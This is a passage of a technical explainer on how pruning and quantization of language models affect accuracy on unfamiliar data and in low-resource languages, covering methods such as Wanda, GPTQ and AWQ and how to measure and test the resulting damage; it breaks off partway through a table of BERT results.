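# How Pruning and Quantization Affect Language Models on Unfamiliar Data and in Other Languages

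## What do pruning and quantization do to a language model?

Pruning and quantization are two common ways to make a language model smaller. Pruning sets some of the model's numbers to zero so that a computer can skip them. Quantization keeps all the numbers but stores each one with fewer bits. Both methods lose information, which can hurt the model's performance more on some tasks than on others. A compressed model may do almost as well as the original on an English test but noticeably worse on unusual text or in a language it learned from little data.

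A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer mostly multiplies the list by large matrices of numbers called weights, which stay fixed after training. The numbers passing through the layers are called activations, and they change with the text. Each output of a matrix multiplication is a weighted sum of the incoming activations, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ..., and each position in the incoming list is called a channel. The dense model is the original, with all its weights at full precision (normally 16 bits each), and is the baseline for judging compressed versions.

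The most obvious reason to compress a language model is to save memory. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022) report in *GPTQ* that the 175 billion weights of OpenAI's GPT-3 take up 326 gigabytes in 16-bit form, more than any single graphics processor (GPU) of the time could hold. Storing each weight in 8 bits halves that figure, and 4 bits cuts it almost to a quarter. Smaller weights also make the model faster, because the GPU has to fetch the weights for every token it generates, and fetching them takes longer than the arithmetic. In *AWQ* (2023), Lin, Tang and colleagues measured 4-bit models running a little over three times as fast as a common 16-bit implementation. They also ran a model with 13 billion weights at 30 tokens a second on a laptop GPU with 8 gigabytes of memory. At 16 bits, the weights alone would need about 26 gigabytes. Chimoto, Elhoushi and Bassett (2026), in *Calibrating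 Beyond English*, call quantization the de facto way to use large models on affordable hardware.

### Rounding the weights

Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest point on a coarse grid. Developers can build the coarse grid into training itself, but at the scale of a large model that is difficult and expensive, so most use post-training quantization, which rounds the weights of a finished model. Marchisio, Dash and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?*, and Marie and Fujita (2025), in *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation*, start from the same symmetric formula. For a set of weights w and N bits:

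scale = max|w| / (2^(N−1) − 1)

stored integer = round(w / scale)

recovered weight = scale × stored integer

The scale is the distance between neighbouring grid points. The denominator puts the largest weight exactly on the last point and keeps the grid symmetric about zero, so that at 4 bits the integers run from −7 to 7. (Lin and colleagues divide by 2^(N−1) instead, which makes the steps slightly finer.)

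For example, a model might have four weights of 0.70, −0.23, 0.12 and 0.04. At 4 bits, the scale is 0.70 / 7 = 0.1. Dividing the weights by the scale gives 7, −2.3, 1.2 and 0.4, which round to 7, −2, 1 and 0. Multiplying back gives 0.7, −0.2, 0.1 and 0. At 2 bits, the denominator is 1 instead of 7, so the scale is 0.70 and the only available values are −0.7, 0 and 0.7. The largest weight stays at 0.7 and the other three round to 0.

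| Bits | Grid points | Scale | 0.70 | −0.23 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 0.0055 | 0.700 | −0.231 | 0.121 | 0.039 |
| 4 | 15 | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.233 | 0.700 | −0.233 | 0.233 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The damage grows unevenly as the number of bits falls. At 8 bits, every weight stays close to its original value. At 3 bits, the weight 0.12 is rounded to almost twice its value because it lies just past the midpoint between two grid points. At 2 bits, three out of four weights round to zero, which in effect prunes them.

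The largest weight alone sets the scale. If the first weight were 7.0 instead of 0.70, the 4-bit scale would be 1.0 and the other three weights would all round to zero. Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) point out in *QLoRA* that one outlier can leave most of the grid unused. The usual remedy is to give smaller sets of weights their own scales. Per-column scaling uses one scale for each output of a layer, while group-wise scaling splits each column into groups, commonly of 128 weights, each with its own scale. The extra scales take up space, so 4-bit storage saves slightly less than three quarters. Dettmers and colleagues calculate that one 32-bit scale for every 64 weights adds half a bit per weight, which they reduce to about an eighth of a bit by quantizing the scales too.

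Weight-only quantization stores the weights at 8 or 4 bits (papers write W8 and W4, with W4-g for group-wise scales) and converts them back to 16-bit numbers just before each multiplication. This saves memory and time spent moving the weights, but the multiplication itself takes as much computation as before. Weight-and-activation quantization also rounds the activations, typically with both at 8 bits (W8A8), so the GPU can multiply small integers directly. Marchisio and colleagues put the gain at up to twice the throughput.

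Activations are harder to round than weights because the software usually has to work out their scale afresh for each input and their outliers are extreme. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) summarises earlier findings that once a model reaches roughly 6 billion weights, a few channels carry activations about 100 times larger than the typical ones, and the model predicts text much worse without them. According to *SmoothQuant* (2022), an 8-bit grid with one shared scale leaves channel i only 2⁸ × mᵢ/m usable levels, where mᵢ is the largest activation in that channel and m is the largest in the whole matrix. A channel whose largest activation is a hundredth of the outlier therefore gets only two or three of the 256 levels. However, the outliers stay in the same channels from token to token, so a method can find them in advance.

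Two names recur in the experiments, NF4 and GGUF. NF4, which Dettmers and colleagues introduced, is a 4-bit format. Its 16 levels follow the quantiles of a normal distribution, so they are closest together near zero, where most weights lie. Each block of 64 weights has its own scale. GGUF is strictly a file format, which stores a model's weights and metadata in a single file, according to Hugging Face's *GGUF* page. It belongs to llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, and allows many levels of rounding. These have labels such as Q8_0, Q4_K_M and Q2_K, in which the first digit gives the approximate number of bits. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026) reports that most llama.cpp users run quantized files. When researchers list "GGUF" as a quantization method, as Marie and Fujita do, they mean one of these group-wise schemes.

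### Removing weights

Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero, based on the idea that many weights barely matter. The share set to zero is called the sparsity, so at 50% sparsity half the weights are zero. Magnitude pruning, the oldest of the methods still in wide use, treats a weight's absolute value as its importance and removes the weights with the smallest values. Of the four weights above, it would remove 0.12 and 0.04 at 50% sparsity.

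In its classic form, pruning happens during training. The software removes a few weights, lets training continue so that the others can adjust, and repeats until it reaches the target sparsity. *To prune, or not to prune* (2017) describes an image classifier pruned this way to 87.5% sparsity. Its accuracy nearly collapsed at one point, then recovered almost as quickly with further training. In *The Low-Resource Double Bind* (2021), Ahia, Kreutzer and Hooker used the same technique to train translation models with 60 million weights to sparsities between 50% and 98%. The extra training is rarely affordable for a model a thousand times larger, so pruning of large language models is mostly one-shot, meaning a single pass over a finished model with no retraining.

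Without the chance to recover, magnitude pruning does badly. Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, applied it to OPT-175B, an open model about the size of GPT-3. Accuracy held up to 10% sparsity and collapsed beyond 30%. Sun and colleagues trace the weakness to the outlier activations. What a weight contributes to the output is its value times the incoming activation, and a tiny weight on a huge channel can contribute more than a large weight on a quiet one. Their method, Wanda (for "weights and activations"), scores the weight that connects input j to output i as

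S_ij = |W_ij| × ‖X_j‖

where ‖X_j‖ is the size of channel j's activations (the square root of their summed squares) over a calibration text, a small sample of text that the method runs through the model for this purpose. Suppose that the channel feeding the weight 0.04 has activations of size 100 and the other three have size 1. The scores are then 0.70, 0.23, 0.12 and 4.0. The smallest weight is now the most important of the four, and at 50% sparsity Wanda removes −0.23 and 0.12 instead.

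Wanda compares weights only with others that feed the same output, so every output loses the same share of its inputs. Sun and colleagues found that this rule also improved magnitude pruning of language models, but not of image classifiers. Wanda prunes the model layer by layer in a single pass, scoring each layer's weights using activations from the already pruned layers before it. At 50% sparsity, the average accuracy of LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, on seven standard tasks fell from 60.0% to 46.9% with magnitude pruning and to 54.2% with Wanda. Larger models lose less accuracy, at least on tests of this kind. The 65-billion-weight version fell from 67.0% to 62.7% with magnitude pruning and to 66.7% with Wanda.

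All of this is unstructured pruning, which leaves the matrices at full size with zeros scattered through them. The model runs faster only if the hardware or software can skip the zeros. Structured pruning removes whole rows or columns of a matrix, attention heads (the parts of a layer that relate tokens to one another), layers, or experts. Experts are the parallel sub-networks of a mixture-of-experts model, only a few of which run for each token. Structured pruning leaves a smaller but otherwise ordinary model, which runs faster on any machine.

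Structured pruning reduces accuracy more than unstructured pruning does. Frantar and Alistarh give the example of ResNet50, an image classifier that can easily be pruned to 90% unstructured sparsity but is hard to prune of more than half its columns, even with extensive retraining. Developers therefore tend to retrain a model after structured pruning. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) does so for a Polish model by distillation, in which the small model learns to reproduce the large one's outputs. The 2:4 pattern is a compromise in which two of every four consecutive weights must be zero, an arrangement that some NVIDIA GPUs can exploit. It removes half the weights, as ordinary 50% sparsity does, but restricts which ones can be removed. When LLaMA-7B is pruned with Wanda, it scores 48.5% with the 2:4 pattern, compared with 54.2% at ordinary 50% sparsity.

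### Keeping each layer's outputs close to the original

Wanda leaves the surviving weights as they were. SparseGPT, for pruning, and GPTQ, for quantization, also adjust them, and the two share one aim. Let W be a layer's original weights, X the activations that reach the layer on the calibration text, and Ŵ the compressed weights. Both methods look for the Ŵ that makes

‖WX − ŴX‖²

as small as possible. The individual weights may drift, provided that the layer's outputs on the calibration text stay close to what they were. Nobody can solve this exactly for a large layer when pruning, because the choice of which weights to remove and the best values for the rest depend on each other, so SparseGPT settles for an approximation. It and GPTQ work through the matrix column by column, and after each removal or rounding they shift the weights still to come so as to cancel as much of the error as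 they can.

The size of the shift comes from the matrix H = XXᵀ, which records how strongly the channels move together on the calibration text. When GPTQ rounds weight q, it adds to the weights it has not yet rounded

−(w_q − round(w_q)) / [H⁻¹]_qq × (column q of H⁻¹)

where "round" means moving to the nearest grid point. SparseGPT uses the same expression with zero in place of the rounded value. The effect is easiest to follow with two of the weights from before, 0.12 and 0.04, on channels whose activations are practically identical. Together they multiply the shared activation by 0.16. Plain 4-bit rounding turns them into 0.1 and 0, a total of 0.10. GPTQ rounds the first to 0.1 and passes the missing 0.02 to the second, which becomes 0.06 and rounds to 0.1, for a total of 0.20. The second weight has ended up further from its original value, but the output is closer: the error is 0.04 instead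 of 0.06.

When channels are uncorrelated, the remaining weights cannot compensate for a removed one. Sun and colleagues show that without these correlations and a small stabilising constant, SparseGPT's measure of importance reduces to the square of Wanda's. Wanda therefore takes much less computation, and its results on LLaMA are about as good. Frantar and colleagues used GPTQ to reduce a model of 175 billion weights to 3 or 4 bits per weight in about four GPU hours. Plain rounding works well at 8 bits but breaks down at 3 or 4.

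In their work on AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization), Lin and colleagues rounded the weights of OPT-6.7B, a smaller relative of OPT-175B, to 3 bits. This raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, from 10.86 to 23.54. Keeping 1% of the channels at 16 bits brought perplexity down to 11.39 when they chose the channels with the largest activations, but only to 22.37 when they chose those with the largest weights. Choosing channels at random gave 24.23. Much of the damage therefore comes from rounding a very small part of the model, and the size of the weights barely helps to locate that part.

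Mixing 16-bit and 3-bit weights in one matrix is awkward for hardware, so AWQ protects the important channels by scaling. It multiplies their weights by a factor before rounding and divides the incoming activations by the same factor, so only the rounding error changes. In the earlier example, plain rounding at 4 bits sends 0.04 to 0. Doubled to 0.08, the weight rounds to 0.1, and halving the activation makes it act as a weight of 0.05. The grid stays as fine as before because 0.70 is still the largest weight in the group. On OPT-6.7B, a factor of 2 for the top 1% of channels brought perplexity to 11.92. A factor of 4 was slightly worse, at 12.36, because some enlarged weights became the largest in their groups and coarsened the grid for the other weights. The full method searches for the best compromise in each layer, with larger factors for channels that have larger activations.

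Wanda, SparseGPT, GPTQ and AWQ all depend on a short calibration text. Sun and colleagues used 128 passages of web text for both Wanda and SparseGPT. A compressed layer whose output stays close to the original's on those passages may differ more on text that activates other channels. Lin and colleagues suspect that GPTQ in particular overfits its sample, because it adjusts weights using detailed correlations between channels, whereas AWQ uses little more than the average activation size of each channel. The sample is usually in English, even when the model is used in other languages.

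### Unfamiliar data and other languages

Out-of-distribution data is test data that differs systematically from the data used to train or fine-tune a model. Such data is easy to identify when the model is small and its training set is known. Ahia and colleagues trained their translation models on Jehovah's Witnesses magazines and tested them on software documentation, Wikipedia sentences and translations of the Quran, among other texts. They could measure the difference by the share of words missing from the training data, which was below 1% in held-out text from the magazines and between 2.7% and 20.4% in the other collections.

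Nobody can be confident that a test set is unfamiliar to a large language model, because nobody knows exactly what is in the enormous body of text it learned from. That text may include the test set or something very like it. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem by building a model small enough to control. It trains the model from scratch, letter by letter, on stories that GPT-4 generated and that should contain no spelling mistakes, then puts a single typo into each of a chosen share of the words. Typos are unfamiliar to this model, but not to one trained on text from the web.

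It is also hard to tell which languages are unfamiliar to a model. Meta lists eight supported languages for Llama 3.1, but Marie and Fujita found that the model could translate some others to some extent, so the list is probably a poor guide to which languages were in the training data. For large models, "out-of-distribution" is therefore a matter of degree. The term can refer to a new subject area, damaged input or a style of writing that is rare in the training data, and a result for one of these may not hold for another.

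Cross-lingual transfer means using in one language what a model learned from data in another. In the standard test, researchers fine-tune a multilingual model on labelled English examples, then have it do the same task in a language such as Swahili, without any labelled examples in that language. *Cross-Lingual Transfer for Low-Resource Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes the approach as a way to apply resources from languages that have many to languages that have few.

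Carry-over between languages is usually partial, and it can be stronger in one direction than the other. *Improving Cross-Lingual Transfer for Sequential Sentence Classification in Research Papers* (2026) reports on models that label the role of each sentence in a scientific paper. Qwen2.5-3B, a small Chinese model, scored 0.611 on average (out of 1) when the training and test languages were the same and 0.525 when they differed. It scored 0.642 when trained on Japanese and tested on Chinese, but only 0.451 when trained on Chinese and tested on Japanese. Compression can therefore hurt performance in a language by damaging what the model learned from text in that language or by damaging the carry-over from English and other large languages.

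The languages with the least text available are often spoken where computing is scarcest, a problem Ahia and colleagues named the low-resource double bind. They grouped 22 languages by how much text is available for each, then compared the groups by the price of a gigabyte of mobile data as a share of monthly income in the country with the most speakers of each language. Mobile data was generally most expensive relative to income where text was scarcest. The measure is rough, since mobile data is only a proxy for access to computing and one country cannot represent all speakers of Hausa. Still, the pattern means that the people with most reason to rely on a compressed model often speak a language that the uncompressed model had already learned less well.

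## How is a compressed model compared with the original?

Uncompressed models usually do worse on unfamiliar data than on familiar data, and worse in Swahili than in English. A compressed model that scores badly in Swahili may therefore have had the same weakness before compression. To attribute the weakness to compression, researchers have to show that it reduced performance more in Swahili than in English, or more on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. Different ways of measuring the reduction can lead to opposite conclusions.

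### A difference of differences

The comparison needs four scores, one for each model on each test:

difference of differences = (compressed − dense, on unfamiliar data) − (compressed − dense, on familiar data)

A negative result means compression did more damage on the unfamiliar data. In comparisons between languages, English serves as the familiar data and the other language as the unfamiliar data.

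In *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding* (2021), Du, Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an early language model with 109 million weights, on MNLI, a task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They tested it on held-out MNLI examples and on HANS, a set of 30,000 synthetic examples that exposes models relying on shortcuts. The unpruned model scored 84.2% on MNLI and 59.8% on HANS. At 60% sparsity, it scored 83.4% and 52.8%. Pruning therefore lowered the score by 0.8 points on familiar data and 7.0 points on unfamiliar data, a difference of differences of −6.2 points. The pruned model scored 30.6 points lower on HANS than on MNLI, but the gap was already 24.4 points before pruning.

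A model should also be able to fail the two tests in the same ways. In *Prune, Don't Merge*, Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026) compared how much compression lowered scores in English and in other languages, using eight compressed versions of two mixture-of-experts models and five tasks from a web-hosting company. Scores fell significantly more in the other languages in 9 of the 40 combinations of version and task, and significantly more in English in none. However, 8 of the 9 came from one task, writing a short advertisement for a web address. The prompt asks the model to open with "This domain is" in the customer's language, and the compressed models often left those words in English. An English answer cannot fail in that way, so the task probably explains part of the gap, which averaged 22.7 points. The average gaps on the other four tasks were 2.7 points or less.

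Compression can also lower a model's scores on the two tests by different amounts without making it less robust. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that, for many kinds of unfamiliar data, though not all, plotting models' accuracy on it against their accuracy on familiar data gives a straight line. If the line has a slope of 1.5, a model that loses 2 points on familiar data should lose 3 on unfamiliar data, whatever the reason for the loss. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022) therefore measures "effective robustness", which is how far a model's score on unfamiliar data is above or below the line for ordinary fine-tuned models. By this standard, a compressed model has become less robust only if it falls below the line, and any loss that leaves it on the line is a general decline in accuracy. The drawback is that drawing the line requires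 scores from many models.

### Points, percentages and ratios

The figures so far are absolute changes, in percentage points. A relative change is the absolute change divided by the dense model's score. In relative terms, pruning lowered the MNLI score in the BERT example by 1.0% and the HANS score by 11.7%.

Du and colleagues combine all four scores in a relative bias ratio. They first express each model's gap as a share of its accuracy on familiar data, then divide the compressed model's gap by the dense model's:

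gap = (familiar accuracy − unfamiliar accuracy) / familiar accuracy

relative bias ratio = compressed model's gap / dense model's gap

The dense model's gap is (84.2 − 59.8) / 84.2 = 0.290, and the pruned model's is (83.4 − 52.8) / 83.4 = 0.367. The ratio of the pruned model's gap to the dense model's is 1.266, so the gap has widened by about 27%.

At 70% sparsity the model scored 81.8% on MNLI and 52.2% on HANS, both worse than at 60%, yet the ratio improved to 1.249. The cause is a chance floor. HANS has two possible answers, so a model that guesses gets about 50%. At 52.8% the model had almost nothing left to lose on HANS, while its MNLI score could still fall a long way. Even complete guessing on HANS would give a ratio of only 1.40 if MNLI accuracy stayed at 84.2%. Counting from the chance level gives a clearer picture. The dense model was 9.8 points above chance on HANS, and pruning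 removed 71% of that margin at 60% sparsity and 78% at 70%. (Scores can fall below chance when a shortcut leads to the wrong answer. On one yes-or-no test, Du and colleagues measured 34.7% for the dense model.)

Low starting scores cause a different problem by inflating relative losses. For one task, Rasymas and Kvedaras had models write marketing emails, which they scored from 0 to 100. With half its experts pruned, Qwen3-30B lost 25.0 of its 70.2 points, and NVIDIA's Nemotron lost 9.8 of its 12.8. Qwen lost more than twice as many points, but its relative loss was 36%, compared with 77% for Nemotron. Relative figures are also noisy when the starting score is this low. With a quarter of its experts pruned, Nemotron's score was 101.8% of the original, with a 95% confidence interval from 89.8% to 115.4%. Models often start with low scores in low-resource languages, so relative losses there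 need the same caution.

The language that appears most damaged by compression can depend on the measure used. Thomas (2026), in *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, used GPTQ with English calibration text to quantize Qwen2.5-3B to 3 bits. The test was GlobalMMLU, which has about 14,000 four-option exam questions per language, so guessing gives 25%. The table also shows the 3-bit model's perplexity on web text divided by the original model's.

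| Language | Dense accuracy | 3-bit accuracy | Change in points | Relative change | Margin above chance lost | Perplexity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 64.7% | 41.8% | −22.9 | −35% | 58% | 1.35 |
| Japanese | 52.1% | 30.7% | −21.4 | −41% | 79% | 3.04 |
| Korean | 50.0% | 28.1% | −21.9 | −44% | 88% | 3.49 |

English lost at least as many points as the other two languages, but it lost the least by every other measure. Each accuracy has a standard error of 0.4 points, so the differences in the points column are barely larger than the noise. The margin above chance is probably the best measure here, since 28.1% on a four-option test is close to the 25% expected from guessing, while 41.8% is well above it.

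### Perplexity and distance from the dense model

Measuring perplexity requires only text, not exam questions, so it is easy to do in many languages. However, its absolute level is a poor basis for comparing languages, because perplexity is an average per token, and a tokenizer that cuts a language into smaller pieces makes each piece easier to predict. Thomas's dense model had a perplexity of 7.99 on Arabic and 13.71 on English, but this doesn't mean it was better at Arabic. Dividing the compressed model's perplexity by the dense model's removes the different starting levels. The Arabic perplexity rose to 34.91 after compression, a ratio of 4.37. The ratio is still per token, so the same ratio in two languages is not exactly the same amount of damage.

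Perplexity is also a poor indicator of which abilities have suffered. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) tested compressed language models for finance on ten tasks. Every compression method reduced performance more on questions that required working with numbers than on classification, and perplexity did not reliably reveal such differences.

Accuracy and perplexity measure how capable a model is. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) distinguishes them from distance measures, which show how far the compressed model's behaviour has moved from the dense model's. The simplest distance measure is the share of flips, answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Many answers can flip even when accuracy hardly changes. In one of Rasymas and Kvedaras's tasks, sorting products into categories, pruning a quarter of Qwen's experts lowered the pass rate by only 1.0 point, but 4.8%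 of the answers went from pass to fail and 3.8% from fail to pass. Only 78% of the chosen categories matched the dense model's.

Two other distances compare the probabilities that the models give to each possible next token. If p is the dense model's probability for a token and q the compressed model's, then

KL divergence = Σ p × log(p / q)

total variation = ½ × Σ |p − q|

where each sum runs over the whole vocabulary and researchers then average the result over a text. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured both on 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models, and counted how often the most likely next token changed. Total variation was a good direct estimate. The share of changed tokens was typically 1.05 times the total variation. For KL divergence, the more common measure, the share grew roughly with the square root,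 and the conversion factor varied fourfold between models and texts. A few tokens with very large divergences can dominate the average, as on a set of mathematics problems where a given KL divergence meant fewer changed tokens than on ordinary text.

A higher KL divergence in Swahili than in English is therefore weak evidence that more of the model's choices changed in Swahili. Felicio's texts were in English apart from some machine-translated Portuguese, so the study doesn't show how much the factor varies between languages.

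### Translation scores and judges

Translation has no single right answer, so researchers compare the output with a reference translation. BLEU counts the words and short phrases the two share, chrF counts shared sequences of characters, and COMET is a neural network trained to predict how people would rate the translation. Marie and Fujita argue against averaging any of these scores across languages. BLEU and chrF penalise languages in which words take many forms, because a wrong ending can spoil the match. COMET is reliable only for comparing systems on the same language pair, and it sometimes gives high scores to outputs that are empty or still in the source language.

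The objection also applies to subtracting one language's change from another's. A loss of 17 points in one language and 2 in another still suggests uneven damage, but losses of 3 and 2 points do not. Marie and Fujita recommend reporting each language separately or comparing ranks.

Even within one language pair, compression can lower a model's score on one metric and raise it on another. When Marie and Fujita translated Bengali into English with Llama 3.1 8B, the uncompressed model scored 72.4 on COMET and 32.6 on chrF. A 2-bit version scored lower on COMET (70.0) but higher on chrF (34.3). The 4-bit version scored lowest on both, at 67.5 and 18.7, although it keeps more of the original precision than the 2-bit version.

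Researchers use human raters or another language model to judge longer or freer answers. Marchisio and colleagues found that automatic scores understated the damage that people noticed in some languages. Model judges are much cheaper than human raters, but they can be inconsistent, and comparing their scores across languages assumes that they are equally strict in each. The scoring rules can also change the result. In the email task, Rasymas and Kvedaras initially used the company's rules, which give zero to any email without an outer HTML tag. The dense Qwen model often left the tag out and scored 26.1, while a version with a quarter of its experts pruned scored 51.3. After the researchers relaxed that rule and another about unsubscribe links, the dense model scored 70.2 and the pruned one 71.1, which was not a significant difference.

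### How much of a difference is noise?

A test is a sample of the questions that a model could face. If a model answers a share p of N questions correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/N). *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the example of HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, where a model with 50% accuracy has a standard error of 4 points. The standard error is about 0.3 points on HANS, which has 30,000 examples. It is about 1.8 points on some of the other unfamiliar test sets in Du and colleagues' study, which have 677 or 712 examples, so a one-point fall on them is weak evidence that the model got worse.

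Researchers can detect smaller changes by comparing the two models question by question. Suppose both answer the same 200 questions. The dense model alone gets 14 right, the compressed model alone gets 6 right, and on the rest they are both right or both wrong. Accuracy has fallen by 4 points. Treating the two scores as independent gives this change a standard error of about 5 points if both accuracies are near 50%. But only the 20 questions on which the models differ help show which is better. If compression were harmless, each of those questions would be equally likely to favor either model, and the standard error would be √20/200, or 2.2 points. The dense model would then be right on 14 or more of the 20 about 6% of the time, so the fall is suggestive but not conclusive.

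Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, applied this method, known as McNemar's test, to Llama and Mistral models. With 20,282 questions, it detected a fall of just 0.3 points in a 70-billion-weight Llama model. They also found that, without any compression, running the same 8-billion-weight model twice flipped 1.3% of its answers, and changing the hardware or serving software flipped up to 2.8%, because computers round intermediate results slightly differently. None of these changes made the model significantly worse.

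The study also shows that counting flips isn't enough to tell whether compression lowers accuracy. Storing the 8-billion-weight model's weights and activations in an 8-bit format flipped 8.7% of answers with no loss of accuracy. Storing the model's attention cache (its record of the preceding text) in 8 bits flipped 9.0%, but accuracy fell by 0.8 points, far more than chance would explain.

A difference between two changes is noisier than either change alone because it combines the errors of both. If English and Swahili each had 200 separate questions and 20 disagreements, the standard error would be 2.2 points for each language's change and 3.2 points for the difference between them, so a gap of 5 points could easily be chance. Testing many languages also produces false alarms. With 40 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, about two will look significant even if there are no real differences,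 so Rasymas and Kvedaras used a stricter threshold. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends publishing question-by-question differences with their standard errors, and gives separate formulas for questions in related groups.

None of these error bars includes random variation from the compression itself. A different calibration sample would produce a slightly different model, but Rasymas and Kvedaras, for example, compressed each version only once. *Damage Predicts Recovery* repeats its pruning with three calibration samples to check for this variation.

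### Choosing an answer and producing one

Multiple-choice tests are easy to score, but they supply the right answer, and the model only has to rate it above the other options. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, tested whether pruned models can still produce the answers they choose. They pruned Qwen3-8B to 50% sparsity with Wanda and gave it 200 questions per language from TyDiQA, a set of questions about short passages in many languages. In the open format, the model had to write the answer. In the multiple-choice format, its answer was whichever of four options it rated most probable.

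One study tested a pruned model on questions that the dense model had answered correctly in both multiple-choice and open formats. In English, the pruned model got 12% of them right in multiple choice but wrong in the open format. The share was 34% in Russian, 35% in Arabic, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali. Multiple choice alone would have hidden most of this damage and much of the difference between languages.

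These shares overstate the net loss, because answers that the dense model got right can only stay the same or get worse. English open-format accuracy fell by only 1.1 points, presumably because some other answers improved, but Swahili accuracy fell by 21.3 points, so the gap between the languages remains. The formats' different starting scores don't explain the result either. As a share of the accuracy that each format had to lose, the average drop was 0.21 for open answers and 0.05 for multiple choice. Replacing the wrong options with ones spelled more like the right answer hardly changed the results.

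The pruned model often still ranked the right answer near the top. When it could choose the right answer but not write it, the answer's first token had a median rank of 3.5, whereas the model normally writes the top-ranked token. Wen and colleagues give the example of a question about when the Azores were discovered, which the dense model answered with "Around 1427" and the pruned model with "the 15th century". The pruned model's answer was less precise but not wrong, since 1427 is in the 15th century. This shows a weakness in the scoring, which looks for the expected words in the answer.

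Sampling several answers recovered many of those lost to pruning. On 100 questions per language, pruning reduced average accuracy from 46.9% to 37.8% when the model always took the most likely token. When the researchers sampled ten answers and counted a success if any was right, the original model scored 57.0% and the pruned model 56.3%. Adding one worked example to the prompt reduced the gap between the two models from 23.5 to 5.5 points in Swahili and from 12.5 to 1.0 in Arabic, but only from 10.0 to 7.5 in Bengali. Sampling ten answers recovered 59% of the pruned model's failures in Swahili but only 12% in Bengali and Telugu, so pruning may have destroyed more of the underlying ability in those two languages.

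The pattern also appeared in Mistral-7B and Phi-3-mini and on a second set of questions. It did not hold for the smaller Qwen3 models, which lost at least as much in multiple choice as in open answers. Calibrating with nine languages instead of only English improved results in both formats but left the gap between them at about 44 points.

He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, found an even sharper split when they removed whole layers from Mistral-7B, either eight attention layers or eight MLP layers (which process each token separately). For document retrieval, they used a related model, E5-Mistral.

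| Test | Dense | Without 8 attention layers | Without 8 MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice (average of 5) | 69.3 | 69.8 | 64.3 |
| Document retrieval (average of 13) | 58.9 | 53.4 | 56.8 |
| Generated answers (average of 5) | 22.3 | 13.2 | 0.8 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics (one of the 5) | 48.4 | 36.2 | 0.0 |

The model without eight MLP layers lost about a sixth of its margin above chance on these multiple-choice tests, where guessing would give about 40%, but almost its entire score on generated answers. Correct guesses therefore do not account for the difference between the two kinds of test. Pruning Qwen-2.5-7B to 50% sparsity with Wanda also hurt its performance on GSM8K much more than on a multiple-choice test. All the benchmarks are in English, so the study does not show whether the difference is larger in other languages.

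He and colleagues trace the problem to the last step before a model picks a token. The final layer gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, or logit, z. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

where T is the temperature, a setting that is normally 1. The researchers removed one layer at a time and compared the results with the dense model's by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional. The internal activations and the logits stayed very similar for most layers, but the probabilities often did not. For small changes Δz in the logits, they derive

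1 − cosine similarity of the probabilities ≈ Var(Δz) / (2T²)

where the variance gives most weight to the tokens that were already most probable. A uniform shift in all the logits has no effect, but unequal shifts among the leading tokens matter a great deal.

Suppose two leading tokens have logits of 10.0 and 9.5, and pruning changes them to 9.7 and 10.0. The cosine similarity between the two pairs of logits is 0.999. But the probabilities go from 62% and 38% to 43% and 57%, a similarity of only 0.93, and the second token is now more likely. In open generation, the model then continues from the new token, so later steps build on different text and errors accumulate. With eight attention layers removed, Qwen-2.5-7B answered a simple arithmetic problem with a jumble of letters and digits. A multiple-choice test takes a single step and compares only a few tokens, such as A, B, C and D, and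 pruning usually left their order unchanged.

This explanation is incomplete, because softmax never changes the order of the tokens. A model that always picks the most likely token would make the same choice from the logits as from the probabilities, and in the example the most likely token had already changed before softmax was applied. The analysis does show that logits can look similar even when the most likely token has changed, and that such changes have many chances to accumulate during generation. This fits the near misses that Wen and colleagues found. The analysis also suggests that multiple-choice tests may be less misleading for quantization than for pruning, because AWQ changed the logits much less than the pruning methods did in He and colleagues' comparison.

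## Does pruning make a model worse on data unlike its training data?

In 2021, Du and colleagues found that pruning made BERT less robust to unfamiliar data, while Ahia and colleagues found that it made small translation models more robust. Experiments on image models show that pruning can have either effect, depending on the method and the model. There is much less evidence on large language models pruned in one shot, and most of it is indirect.

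### Shortcuts in BERT

Du and colleagues chose tests on which common shortcuts fail. In MNLI, when two sentences share most of their words, one often follows from the other, so a model can do well by checking for overlap. HANS tests models on pairs like "the lawyer thanked the judge" and "the judge thanked the lawyer", which share every word even though neither follows from the other.

They ran similar tests for two other tasks. In FEVER, the model must decide whether a piece of evidence supports a claim, but it can often guess the answer from the wording of the claim. Two "symmetric" test sets remove that clue. In QQP, the model must decide whether two questions mean the same thing, and the PAWS test sets contain pairs that have nearly the same words but may differ in meaning. They removed the smallest weights while fine-tuning BERT on each task, and averaged the results of three runs.

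| Test set | Examples | Dense | 20% sparse | 60% sparse | Change at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, familiar | | 84.2 | 84.4 | 83.4 | −0.8 |
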